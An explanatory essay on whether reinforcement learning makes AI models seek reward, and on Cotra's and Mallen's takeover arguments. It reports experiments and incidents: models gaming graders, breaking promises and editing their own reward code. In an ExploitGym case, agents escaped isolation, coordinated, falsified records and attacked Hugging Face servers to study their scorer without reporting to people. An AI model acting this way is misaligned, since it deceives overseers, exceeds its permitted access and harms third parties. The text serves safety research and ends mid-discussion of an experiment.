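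None of this makes reward-seeking impossible. If someone eats a pizza while thinking about how rewarding it will be, the reward strengthens that thought too. In 2022 Turner believed that an AI early in its training wouldn't have such thoughts. He has since withdrawn that claim for language models, which are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. That text also includes many stories in which clever AIs seek reward, and the models might copy those AIs.

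Turner now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he used to, but still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously. To prove him wrong, a model would have to choose higher reward over finishing the task when the two conflict, more than 70 per cent of the time and across varied tasks. It would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself, without having been taught to.

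### Cotra's replies

Cotra replied to Turner in the comments on her post that she was agnostic about whether Alex would want reward for its own sake, because her claim was about its behaviour. Alex can work out which actions would score best, just as it can write a sonnet. Using this ability raises its score, so training pushes it to use the ability more often. Both a model that wanted only reward and a model that wanted paperclips in the distant future would behave this way.

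Turner asked where this pressure would come from, since Magma would hardly throw away an impressive AI for missing some reward once. Cotra replied that she meant gradient descent, which adjusts the model's weights in response to small differences in score, whether or not anyone at Magma is satisfied with the model.

Another commenter doubted that the differences in reward would be large enough to matter. Alex could learn what people like before it understood its own situation, and those habits would keep earning high scores afterwards. The commenter expected the habits to lose Alex reward only through rare accidents, such as an operator's mistake. Cotra thought instead that in basically every complex episode Alex could do slightly better by thinking about the reward and being a little less than forthright.

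Whether training on reward produces a model that wants reward probably depends on the kind of work. If 20 coding problems in 1,000 have a faulty test, a model that thinks about the grader has an advantage over one that simply fixes bugs only on those 20. On the rest, thinking about the grader gains nothing and may waste time. When people judge business advice, a model may be able to flatter them in almost every answer. The pressure Cotra describes is real in both cases, but a developer can remove much of it from the coding problems by repairing the faulty tests.

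Cotra also argued that Alex would try to seize control even if it didn't want reward. She compared Magma to people trying to control a technologically advanced alien species through rewards and punishments, while deciding which aliens continue to exist. Whatever the aliens want, they could probably get more of it if people weren't controlling them.

The commenter thought a wish to help people would remain a large part of what Alex wants after training, because helping people almost never lowers the score. A coup would then go against much of Alex's motivation. Cotra grants that such a wish is more likely to develop than a random goal like making paperclips, but expects many other drives to raise the score as well, including some that people wouldn't understand.

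Cotra's comparison with aliens works much less well for a short-sighted model. The aliens want to go on existing and to shape their own future. A model that wants a particular bug fixed within the hour has no such interests, and the people who control it want the bug fixed too. It would gain from escaping their control only if they were about to interrupt it. The argument about other motives therefore supports Cotra's conclusion that Alex takes over, but only if Alex has longer-term goals. It gives little support to the claim that a model that cares only about the present episode would seize anything.

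The claim that an AI could seize control of its reward process depends on the model wanting reward in particular. People can withhold, correct or delay a reward within the episode, which gives a model that wants it a reason to take control from them. Cotra's argument about behaviour doesn't settle whether a model wants reward, because schemers and episode-reward seekers would both get through the same training.

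### Approval, finished work or a number

A model might want users to be pleased, or the software to run, rather than want reward itself. Changing its recorded reward from 0 to 1 would then gain it nothing. It could still flatter people or hide mistakes, but it would have no reason to seize the data centre.

Training can separate these motives only where they lead to different scores. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and his colleague Buck Shlegeris propose comparing motives by asking what a model with each one would do, and whether those actions would cause training to strengthen that motive. One of their examples is a model that wants a high number in the log files. If it edits the log but not the reward that training uses, the edit doesn't strengthen that motive. Editing the reward that training uses would strengthen whatever led to the edit, but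 only if the model made the edit during training.

Several people who discussed Turner's and Cotra's posts thought this would rarely happen. One suspected that a model would be unlikely to stumble on such an opportunity in a professionally run training system, even if nobody had taken special care to protect the reward. Another called it a specific and non-trivial hypothesis that a model that had learned to earn reward by doing tasks would go on to earn it by taking over the training system.

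A third commenter, who found it plausible that an AI would grab power for reward, replied that reward is a central part of the training data, so a model could learn to care about it as it learns to care about anything else. This is less convincing for language models that never see their scores. They do see tests, instructions and error messages, and their training text describes how developers grade models. From this, it is easier for a model to learn to want to pass whatever check comes next than to want a high score stored in a database.

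A model that wants to pass the check might still tamper with it, since it can get the grader to return "pass" by rewriting the grader as well as by fixing the code. Rewriting the grader wouldn't help a model that wants working software. So the objection is reassuring only if the model wants something it can't get by controlling the reward process, and developers can't tell from a test score alone whether it does.

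### Reward, reinforcement or deployment

In his January 2026 essay for Redwood Research, Mallen argues that anyone who finds reward-seeking plausible should also take several related motives seriously. He uses the term fitness-seekers for models that want to be selected by training, or want something that leads almost directly to being selected. He thinks they may be more likely than schemers because a schemer has to reason that a good score now will help it with some later goal. This extra reasoning may disappear during training because a model never needs it to score well.

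A commenter on the essay wasn't sure that a single goal such as reward would be simpler to learn than a collection of habits. If "seek reward" gives a model little more guidance than "do well on tests", there is no strong reason to expect training to favor it. Mallen himself says it is far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise.

He compares three pure cases.

| What the model wants | What it would give up | Risk of direct takeover, in Mallen's view |
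|---|---|---|
| High reward on this episode | Being used again | Depends on how long it thinks the episode is |
| Strong reinforcement of its current action | Reward that doesn't count towards that action | Perhaps lower than for an episode-reward seeker |
| Influence on what AI does in deployment | Reward on this episode, if that keeps it in use | Fairly high in the end if developers never remove it |

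Mallen says his comparison of takeover risks is weakly held and based on rough reasoning, and he thinks much of the danger from fitness-seekers is less direct.

Reinforcement differs from reward because training may credit each action separately. In the basic method, it strengthens an action according to the rewards that come after it, a quantity called the return:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward that immediately follows the action, r₁ and r₂ are the rewards one and two steps later, and γ is a number from 0 to 1. The lower γ is, the less later rewards count. Suppose γ is 1 and an episode has three actions. If the only reward is a 1 at the end, every action has a return of 1, and a model that wants return behaves like one that wants reward on the episode. If the only reward is instead a 1 after the first action, the second and third actions have a return of 0. At those two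 steps, a model that cared only about the return of its current action would not care about the reward it had already received.

Language models usually get a single reward at the end of an episode, so training rarely distinguishes a model that wants reward for its current action from one that wants reward for the whole episode. An opportunity to seize control might reveal the difference. One action is rarely enough to take over a data centre, and a model that cares only about its current action would have trouble relying on its other actions in the episode, just as separate copies would have trouble trusting each other. Mallen isn't much reassured by this, because a slight inclination to cooperate could be enough for a takeover.

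An influence-seeker is more patient, and might turn down an easy high score if taking it would lead developers to replace the model. If developers used it as a monitor, it might even protect a misbehaving copy of itself, since reporting the copy could get both withdrawn. Mallen expects it to avoid notice until it is confident it can overpower people, and thinks it would then quite possibly do so, because nobody can replace a model that has total power.

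Training could move a model from one of these motives to another. If developers find a model that grabs its reward and train the behaviour away, they may get a model that has stopped caring about reward, or one that has learned to care about staying in use. In the second case, episode-reward seeking would be an early stage that developers notice and partly remove, and a model that later seized control would have longer-term aims.

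### Teaching a model false beliefs about its grader

All these arguments predict how a model's behaviour should depend on what it believes about its grader. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing those beliefs and observing the effect on behaviour. They work at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour.

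The researchers couldn't tell the model in its instructions what the grader liked, because a capable model may recognise such a statement as a test. In some transcripts, a model chose to please users because it thought graders would reward this choice, which makes the result impossible to interpret. So the researchers used training to give the model the belief. They had a language model write thousands of invented documents, including news articles, internal memos and academic papers, that all took the claim for granted. Then they trained the model to predict this text, as it had once learned to predict real text. The documents described only what people or graders preferred and never showed an AI acting on it, so the model couldn't copy an example.

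The researchers' early attempts used documents about one party's preferences at a time and failed. A model that learned that the grader liked a certain style might adopt it to please the grader or conclude that users must like it too. One test model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that European law required a certain coding style. It adopted the style because it reasoned that the leadership must want to obey the law.

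They therefore gave two copies of the model opposite accounts of what the grader and OpenAI's leadership prefer. One copy read that the grader prefers single quotation marks in code and the leadership prefers double ones, and the other read the reverse. Python treats the two kinds of quotation mark alike, so neither choice makes the code better. If both copies use the same quotation marks, their beliefs about the grader make no difference. If each copy uses the marks it thinks the grader likes, the difference between them measures how far the model sides with the grader.

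The researchers first tried this on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI has published. They had trained one version to please users, one to please graders and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party every time on short Python problems. On three harder sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training, which is plausible because the original model already favoured the grader, but the result also means that the method can miss a motive.

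### What happened during o3's training

The main experiment used four checkpoints of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, versions of its weights saved at different points in a long run of reinforcement learning. The run was meant to make the model more capable and included no safety training, so the checkpoints are not the o3 that OpenAI released. The researchers trained 36 copies of each checkpoint on different combinations of beliefs about coding style, then gave them 14 sets of coding tasks.

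The copies sided with the grader more and more as training went on, whether the documents set it against users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. When the documents set two of the other parties against each other, the copies' behaviour changed comparatively little. The trend was clear on short problems but mixed on a set of programming exercises closer to the work that companies want from agents.

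Quotation marks are trivial, so the researchers also tested honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, but it could then finish its coding work only by using that tool. Some copies of the model had read that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. Others had read that the grader rewards honesty while the leadership wants the task finished.

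| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In one transcript, a late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader would run unit tests, made the promise and used the tool anyway. The researchers chose this transcript as an illustration. In a second test, which put the model under pressure to falsify a regulatory report, the late checkpoint's behavior again depended much more than the early one's on what it believed about the grader.

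The late checkpoint already broke the promise close to 87 per cent of the time before it read any documents, so the documents about a grader that rewards finishing the task didn't make it more dishonest. Most of the change came from the copies that believed the grader rewards honesty. They kept their promise nine times in ten, even though they had read that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. This is some of the best evidence against Turner's view that training mainly strengthens habits of doing the task, because a belief about the grader would not so easily override a simple habit of finishing tasks.

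Companies have also found signs that their models think about graders without mentioning them. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity showed such signs in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, although neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading. When Anthropic weakened the internal representation of the grader in a later model, Claude Fable 5, the model's training reward fell. We would expect this if, as Cotra argues, thinking about the grader helps a model to score well.

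### Models trained to cheat

If rewarding a model for cheating teaches it only a particular trick, the training shouldn't make its choice of coding style depend more on what it believes about the grader. Højmark and colleagues tested this on models that researchers at Redwood Research had trained on coding problems. The training rewarded any program that passed the tests, and the models learned to rewrite the test files.

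On short Python problems, the researchers compared how often each model built lists in the style the grader supposedly preferred. The average difference between copies with opposite beliefs about that preference was 33 percentage points for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 points for the version that had learned to cheat. The documents never mentioned test files, so the model seems to have learned something more general than one way to cheat.

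Kimi K2.5, another model that had learned to cheat, changed much less, from 2 points to 15. Redwood's researchers had independently noticed that this model learned to cheat more slowly. The same kind of training can evidently produce very different amounts of reward-seeking, so it is hard to predict how much an ordinary training run at another company would produce. The evidence for a steady rise during training also comes only from the o3 run.

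### From pleasing a grader to taking its place

Siding with the grader is much less extreme than seizing the reward process. In all of these tasks, the grader stayed in charge and the model did what it thought the grader liked. A model loses nothing by picking quotation marks to suit its grader. Breaking a promise is more serious, but it doesn't show that the model would fight people for control. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a reward-seeker might, in the limit, try to take the reward process, but their experiments gave no model the chance to do so.

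Their measure also counts a model as reward-seeking if it acts on its beliefs about the grader, whatever its reason. An episode-reward seeker and a schemer that is biding its time would both side with the grader, and the researchers say their definition doesn't distinguish them. None of the tasks made a model choose between a better score now and a better position later, so the results don't show how short-sighted the o3 checkpoints were.

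The study comes closer to meeting Turner's test than earlier evidence about reward hacking, because it separates the grader's wishes from the task. But the test also requires the model to try to influence the reward signal itself. The evidence on what models have done when they could reach their own scorers is separate.

Training on the invented documents might also have changed the models in ways the researchers didn't intend, and they checked this only in part. They had to revise the documents many times before the method worked reliably. If they found no reward-seeking in a new model, they couldn't be sure whether the model lacked the motive or the documents had failed. Future models might notice that someone had planted a belief and hide their reaction to it.

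### When nobody gives a reward

Most AI systems do most of their work without any reward. For example, a model that writes a report for a user often gets no score. Højmark and colleagues argue that nothing then keeps a reward-seeker behaving as developers intend, because it was seeking the grader's approval and there is no grader.

Mallen finds such a model hard to predict and distinguishes two possibilities. The model might always act as if it were in training, however strong the evidence that it isn't. Or it might care about reward only in proportion to the chance that it is in training, so its other motives would increasingly determine its behavior as that chance falls.

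Suppose a model values a high score at 1 and honest work at 0.05, and could score better by cheating. If it always assumes that it is in training, it cheats. If it instead weights the score by the chance that it is in training, a 10 per cent chance makes the score worth 0.1, and it still cheats. At 1 per cent the score is worth only 0.01, so it does the work honestly. A slight desire for long-term power would likewise guide the model's behaviour when it thinks training is very unlikely. Redwood Research expects much of the risk to come from models that are only partly fitness-seeking and otherwise harmless, and in this situation their behaviour would depend on their other motivations.

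Training may favour models that always assume they are in training, because a model that tries less hard whenever it wrongly thinks training has stopped will lose some reward. But this pressure could be weak, because a model that never sees strong evidence of deployment during training won't make that mistake.

A model that always assumed it was in training might be even less likely to attempt a real seizure. If it were given access to the company's real servers, it might conclude that this was probably a test that people were watching, and it would then behave as it does in tests. That would protect people only if the developers' tests had taught it that tampering fails.

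The goal may also change. Mallen suspects that a wish for reward on the current episode wouldn't survive much reflection, because a model that cares only about the present has little reason to pass its goal on, while even a faint long-term goal gives it a reason to do so. The idea of reward also becomes hard to apply once a model considers more unusual options. If it controlled the whole reward process, for example, it would have to decide what still counted as a high reward, and it might settle on something that lasts much longer than an episode.

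Developers can avoid some of this uncertainty by continuing to score and train the model while people use it, as Cursor does. Mallen thinks they quite plausibly will if a reward-seeking model would otherwise behave badly. An episode-reward seeker would then have the same reason to do good work for customers as it had in training, but unlike a model with fixed weights and no scores, it would also have a reward process to take over.

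## What models have done to their own scoring

In the tests on OpenAI's o3, no copy had a chance to reach its grader. Some other models that had the chance took it. The cases range from a model that edited its own reward code in a laboratory to hundreds of agents that broke into another company's servers, mostly to try to learn how a scorer worked.

### Rewriting a reward in the laboratory

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether minor cheating leads a language model to more serious cheating. They trained the model on a sequence of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways. At first the model earned reward by agreeing with a user's politics. Later it could earn reward by changing a checklist so that unfinished work looked finished. Then the researchers gave it the ability to edit the code that computed its own reward, which they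 had never trained it to do.

The model rewrote the code in 45 of 32,768 attempts, about one in 730, and in seven of those it also hid the change. A model that had not gone through the sequence never rewrote the code in 100,000 attempts. When the researchers trained the model to stop gaming the early tasks, it tampered less often but did not stop.

A rate of one in 730 is low, and the researchers had arranged the sequence to see whether tampering would follow. But the result bears on Alex Turner's argument that an AI that never tampers during training is never reinforced for tampering. The researchers had not reinforced this model for editing its reward, but it occasionally did so after learning to flatter people and falsify checklists. The model tampered with its reward but did not seize control of it, because it did not lock anyone out of the code.

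In November 2025, Anthropic researchers reported an experiment that was closer to ordinary training than earlier ones. They had a model read invented documents about ways of cheating, then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding environments from the company's real training. Around the time the model began to cheat successfully in more than 2 per cent of episodes, it began to behave worse on all six tests of other kinds of misbehaviour. When the researchers penalised cheating in a comparison run on the same environments, the model's behaviour on those tests did not get worse.

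The documents gave the model a head start, so the experiment doesn't show how often an ordinary training run would reach that point. But it suggests that a model which learns to cheat may not end up seeking only episode reward. The wider misbehaviour could come from bad habits or from aims that last longer than an episode, and a short horizon doesn't protect against either.

### Cheating in everyday tests

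Models also cheat without being trained to do so for an experiment. NIST, the US government's standards institute, quotes METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, on agents that tried to raise their scores "by modifying the tests or scoring code", often successfully. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a survey by MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about advanced AI, finds that many of this year's cases look deliberate and that the cheats now involve more steps. It cites a researcher who found that the model wrote out a justification in 72 per cent of reward-hacking episodes, often treating the cheat as a legitimate way to solve the problem.

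How often models cheat depends heavily on how easy it is. *CheatBench* (2026), a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety, covers ten kinds of task, including mathematics, research and programming. Its designers plant a shortcut to a ready-made answer in each task and don't expressly forbid the model to use it. Infobae's *Las IA más tramposas quedan al descubierto, según estudio* (2026) reports rates of attempted cheating from 48.2 per cent for OpenAI's Astra to 81.5 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.6. One Anthropic model cheated in 5 per cent of certain game tasks and in all the report-writing and research tasks. Later figures in IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* put Claude Opus 5.5 at 11 per cent and the next-lowest model at 39 per cent.

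Infobae also describes a Claude model that failed seven times to design a protein. It then found a file of another agent's designs, wrote that it shouldn't look at or copy them, and opened the file in its next step, so ignorance of the rules can't explain what it did. But copying an answer left within reach is very different from interfering with the scorer. *CheatBench* also warns that the wording of a task, the tools a model may use and the behaviour of the grader all affect the rates.

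Long tasks without planted answers produce far less cheating. *OWE-Bench* (2026) covers 2,912 trials of fourteen models doing extended engineering work. Reviewing models read every trial, and people checked each finding. They found 38 attempts, or 1.3 per cent, to pursue the score without doing the work, for example by altering the checking software or hunting for hidden answers. No attempt to tamper with the grader raised a score, because the grader ran its own clean copy of the code. Eight attempts of other kinds earned some credit, which the benchmark's designers then cancelled.

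These agents seem to have had little to gain from tampering. It had almost no chance of working, and the benchmark appears to give partial credit, which they would have put at risk. A rational reward-seeker would therefore lean towards honest work. But we would also expect a low rate of tampering from models that hardly want reward at all, so we can't tell from the rate which kind of model these are.

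### The attack on Hugging Face

ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, gives an agent software with a known weakness, which the agent must use to retrieve a hidden string of characters called a flag. Jingxuan He, one of the researchers behind the test, told Bloomberg that they had expected models to cheat and had built a way to detect it. He said that in earlier cases the models had stayed inside the isolated environment that the testers gave them (Doan and Anderson, *Creator of Test That OpenAI Models Tried to Cheat Sounds Alarm*).

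That changed in July 2026, when OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. OpenAI meant them to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and by 13 July they had sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Cotra wrote the 2022 scenario about Alex. Greenblatt is the chief scientist of Redwood Research. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

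Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without doing it. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a second check of their work records would disqualify any agent that had obtained the flag in the wrong way. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI never ran that check, so the agents could have cheated successfully by submitting the flag.

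Hundreds of agents spent days on a scorer that existed mainly in their reasoning. They worked on plans to swap the software they had to break into for an easier version, to falsify the record of their own actions, and to tamper with the scoring itself. At least 20 per cent of the agents studied showed a clear interest in falsifying their records. About 7 per cent of the records contain false entries, though those the investigators found were small and obvious tests.

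This work led to the attack on Hugging Face, where the agents hoped to find records of earlier ExploitGym runs that might reveal how the scorer worked. The investigators had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing for several motives per agent.

| Motive for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
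| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared computers or login details | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The same model judged that about 60 agents were mainly interested in the scorer and about 30 in solutions or records. OpenAI's technical report on the incident instead emphasizes agents that were trying to find or steal answers. The difference matters because stealing an answer is ordinary reward hacking, while studying a scorer to fool it is preparation for tampering. Many agents were probably interested in both, since a record of someone else's attempt might contain an answer as well as a clue about the scorer.

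The investigators acknowledge weaknesses in their evidence. They spent six days at OpenAI, which supplied the data and could remove non-public information from their report, though they say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They couldn't question the research model that did most of the damage. The roughly 1,300 transcripts were far too long for them to read, so they gave most of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, the public model that had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes that they didn't catch for some time, and they can't rule out that it misled them. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that one of them half-seriously called the exercise a "slop-vestigation". The broad numbers are fairly reliable because they come from message logs, but the account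 of the models' motives is less reliable.

### Reaching the scorer without holding it

The agents went well outside their task to reach the process that would score them. Most earlier evidence of reward hacking concerned a flaw in a task or a test file on the same computer. In this case, according to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of the production units that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. Their control spread outwards from the score roughly as the argument about safeguards predicts. It went from a flag to a record, then to the scorer, and then to a company that might have information about the scorer.

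But the agents never controlled the scorer, and the attack gave them little useful information about it. They also didn't fight to keep the access they had gained. On 12 July a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, probably because an outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. Wijk and colleagues quote several of them reacting to the loss of access. One guessed that the service was overloaded and decided to wait, and another told the others that a password had stopped working. This falls well short of seizing control, since the agents hardly seem to have noticed that anyone was trying to take the access back.

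The claim that no agent wanted lasting access needs some qualification. OpenAI reports that agents in an earlier ExploitGym run controlled one of its internal servers from 26 June to 4 July and created an administrator account there that would outlast their work. OpenAI took the server offline on 5 July. By 13 July the agents in the new run had administrator access to its replacement, but the investigators don't know whether or how they used it. The access seems to have served the tasks at hand, but people had to remove it twice.

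### Tasks that nobody could solve

Most of the agents that used the message board had a task they couldn't do. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs can't be broken into through the specified weakness. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 per cent, had never been solved by any model. Yet 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. Relative to their number, the unsolved tasks came up about 47 times as often as the rest.

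Cheating also couldn't lower the score of an agent that couldn't solve its task. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, relaying a Fortune article published on 16 October 2026, describes an analysis of the July test's scoring by Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors. They found that an agent that couldn't answer got the same failing mark whether it admitted this or the scorer caught it cheating. Knox thinks this scoring rule was probably one of the causes of the agents' behaviour.

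His observation describes the case in which the seizure threshold falls to zero. It can't be the whole explanation, because the scoring was the same for every task, yet agents with solvable tasks rarely appeared on the board. Those agents had a decent chance of passing honestly, and cheating would have put that chance at risk. The scoring rule and the hopeless task seem to have mattered together, which fits the formula.

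Time also mattered. OpenAI gave its agents very different allowances for reasoning, and those with larger allowances were more likely to end up on the message board. The longest runs lasted days. An agent given an hour for an impossible task might simply have failed.

An agent that wanted only to do its job would also search widely when it got stuck, which fits the early stages, when some agents cooperated on honest solutions. It fits less well with the many agents that concluded nobody could do their task in the intended way, then kept trying to make it look as if they had. A false record of breaking into the software would be useful to an agent that wanted to pass, but not to one that wanted the software broken into as instructed.

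### A test with no reward

No reward was at stake in July, because ExploitGym was an evaluation and its scores would not have changed any model's weights. A model that wanted reward only during actual training therefore had no reason to attack anything. Alex Mallen's suggestion that a model might always act as if it were in training would explain the agents' efforts, as would a habit of pursuing any available score.

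The gap between evaluation and training is smaller than it looks, because OpenAI reviewed the training of the models involved and found that this training had rewarded similar conduct. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not see. It obtained the library and copied it into its answer, and training reinforced this. Another agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, using a page that had no way to set the time. It took control of the computer it was working on, changed the time and earned its reward. OpenAI reports that cheating became more frequent over the training runs behind the incident, and that probing of off-limits systems became more frequent in one of them.

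Financiarul reports that Anthropic deliberately and repeatedly rewarded a model for using known loopholes, then found that it was more likely to break rules in new simulations. In a hacking exercise, the model attacked systems outside its assignment to get the right answers.

Some of this fits Turner's view. Training strengthened certain actions, such as reaching for forbidden tools when the permitted ones fail, and the agents later repeated them. Habit is a weaker explanation for the missing flag. The agents had answers that would have passed, and a model that had only learned to submit correct answers would have submitted them. These agents held back because of a false belief about how the scorer worked. Højmark and colleagues planted beliefs about the grader in o3 and found that its behavior depended on them too. The July agents picked up their belief from a research paper on their own.

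### Agents that gave up their own score

Some of the July agents lowered their own scores to raise another's, or were prepared to, which a pure episode-reward seeker would never do. The group wanted to know what happened when an agent submitted its work and the scorer started, but an agent stops running at that point and can't report back. Several agents therefore rigged their own submissions so that the others would learn something, though this might ruin their own result. Others agreed to disable the software they were supposed to break into, knowing they would almost certainly fail if the experiment went wrong.

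Coordinating agents recruited these volunteers and pressured them to take part. They looked for agents that had little time left or had already seen their flag, because the group believed the scorer would disqualify those agents anyway. One agent with a very large allowance left worried about ending its run early, but agreed after reasoning that its own prospects were "maybe already near zero". Another promised to take part, then tried to delay by two hours, and appears to have gone through with it after a reminder that its sacrifice would "save hundreds" of others.

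There is still a good deal of self-interest in this behavior. Agents were most willing to make sacrifices when they thought they had little to lose. The agent that first proposed rigging a submission removed its own device shortly before finishing, because it judged that the risk to its task outweighed the value of what the others would learn. But if an agent expects to score zero whatever it does, self-interest gives it no reason to go to the trouble of helping. The agents also didn't leave the work to others, as one might expect of copies that each wanted only their own score.

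OpenAI thinks the cooperation came partly from training. It trains its models to work with copies of themselves through an official tool, and it found that they sometimes kept cooperating through improvised channels when the tool was switched off. Training rewarded this improvised cooperation too. The model may have learned to help other agents regardless of whose score it raises.

The July agents' readiness to cooperate makes it less likely that they were episode-reward seekers, but it gives more reason to worry about them. Selfish copies should find it hard to trust one another, yet over 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board during the main period quickly joined the attack, even though they often noted that it was outside their task. One wrote that its task was impossible, that its peers were taking part and that "We should continue."

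Searches of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered telling a person, and none that did. They reasoned that reporting wasn't their task, or that they had no way to reach anyone. Nobody had promised the agents anything for reporting, so their silence can't show whether they were loyal or indifferent. A few agents did hold back. One recognised the uploads to Hugging Face as malicious and stayed out, and another vetoed a plan to e-mail a researcher under false pretences.

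Copying may explain much of why the attack grew so quickly. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Of the agents told that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy. Among agents that saw a teammate cheat successfully, 94 per cent also cheated.

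Some of Vaid's other results are harder to explain if agents weigh up their chances. After an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34 per cent of agents still cheated. On a new problem with nothing to copy, 70 per cent of the agents that had earlier seen a cheat succeed cheated again, against 32 per cent of those that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, against 2 per cent of the others. The agents were cheating to pass an automated check, not attacking the check itself. Still, if one agent in a large group tries to tamper with its scoring, the rest may follow without having worked out that tampering is worthwhile.

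### More than halfway to a takeover?

Cotra wrote on her Substack in late August that, compared with the incidents of six months earlier, this one felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She meant that it was more than halfway from the typical reward hack of early 2026, in which a single agent edits a test or opens a file of answers, to a takeover that begins inside an AI company. Mother Jones quotes the phrase, which is easy to misread as a probability.

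In her view, the incident had moved along that line in several respects at once, including the number of agents, the ambition of their plans, and their willingness to cooperate and to falsify records. Another jump of the same size might lead agents to keep a hidden group of copies running inside the company, which she expected models to be capable of within about six months. The group could recruit newer, more capable models and weaken the systems meant to detect it. As the company handed more of its work to models, the group could end up running the company while governments and armies depended on its products.

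Cotra concedes that the July agents were not trying hard to hide from people or to play a long game. This matters a lot for a model that wants only this episode's reward, because a hidden group of copies is worth maintaining only to something that cares what happens after its own run ends. But the July agents did a surprising amount to benefit later ones. When the agent that started the main message board was running out of time, another agent arrived with the same task and a larger allowance, and the first agent handed over its notes and unfinished projects. Projects outlived the agents that began them without any single agent needing a long-term goal.

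Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge described the incident in calmer terms, though not in reply to Cotra's estimate. He told Fortune (2026) in July, before the investigators had published anything, that the models had followed the goal they were set in an unexpected way and had not departed from it. Whether he is right depends on what the goal was. The agents knowingly broke their instructions, which told each of them to use one particular weakness and said that any other approach would fail. If the goal was a passing score, they did stick to it, which is the behaviour that people who worry about reward-seeking expect.

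Moody (2026), writing on the technology site Techdirt, objects to the word "rogue" because he thinks it unhelpfully treats software as a person. He also reports growing concern among researchers and calls for a slowdown.

One reader of Cotra's post listed the usual routes to a takeover, including new weapons, a sudden coup by robots and superhuman persuasion, and doubted that most of them would be available within six months. Another thought she was predicting only the first step in that time, a hidden deployment inside a company, with the rest to follow later if nobody found it.

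## What developers could do, and where each measure fails

The simplest response to a model that attacks its scorer is to give the model a very low score. Cursor did something similar when it began counting Composer's broken tool calls as failures. A penalty lowers the reward for a failed attempt, which raises the seizure threshold. It also changes the model's weights, which may change its goals.

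### Punishing a caught attempt

In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, Ajeya Cotra expects Magma, her hypothetical AI company, to respond to a failed coup by its model, Alex, with a large negative reward. She thinks this would probably make Alex "more patient and calculating" and make it harder for researchers to understand Alex or see further warning signs. An AI that wants only this episode's reward gains nothing by waiting for a later episode, so the penalty would have to change what it wants before it would wait.

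Alex Mallen of Redwood Research thinks repeated penalties might act as a "ratchet" that turns a short-sighted model into one with longer-term goals. Developers find some misbehaviour, train against it, and then look for more, while the rest of training continues to reward high scores, including some that the model gets by cheating. The model that does best under both pressures cheats only where nobody looks. A schemer, or a model that wants to stay in use, has a reason to do this deliberately, while a model that wants only this episode's reward is more likely to get caught.

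Suppose a training run has a 60 per cent chance of producing an episode-reward seeker, a 30 per cent chance of producing a model that wants the task done, and a 10 per cent chance of producing a schemer. The developers' tests catch every episode-reward seeker, and the developers restart training from scratch whenever they catch one. The model that finally passes has a 25 per cent chance of being a schemer, up from 10, and a 75 per cent chance of being the model they wanted, up from 30. The tests can't tell these two apart, so the wanted model remains three times as likely as the schemer.

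Starting again is expensive, so developers will be tempted to keep training the model they caught until it passes, which could be worse. The model might pass because it no longer wants reward or because it has learned to recognise inspections, and the second may be easier to learn. Mallen knows of no great way to correct a misaligned model except training against its misbehaviour, and he isn't confident that this works.

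A Google DeepMind experiment in *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) shows how a penalty can teach a model to hide what it is doing. The researchers trained a language model to handle invented loan applications in two steps. The model first rewrote the application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it after seeing only the rewritten text. A second model, the monitor, lowered the score if the rewrite mentioned nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70 per cent of the time.

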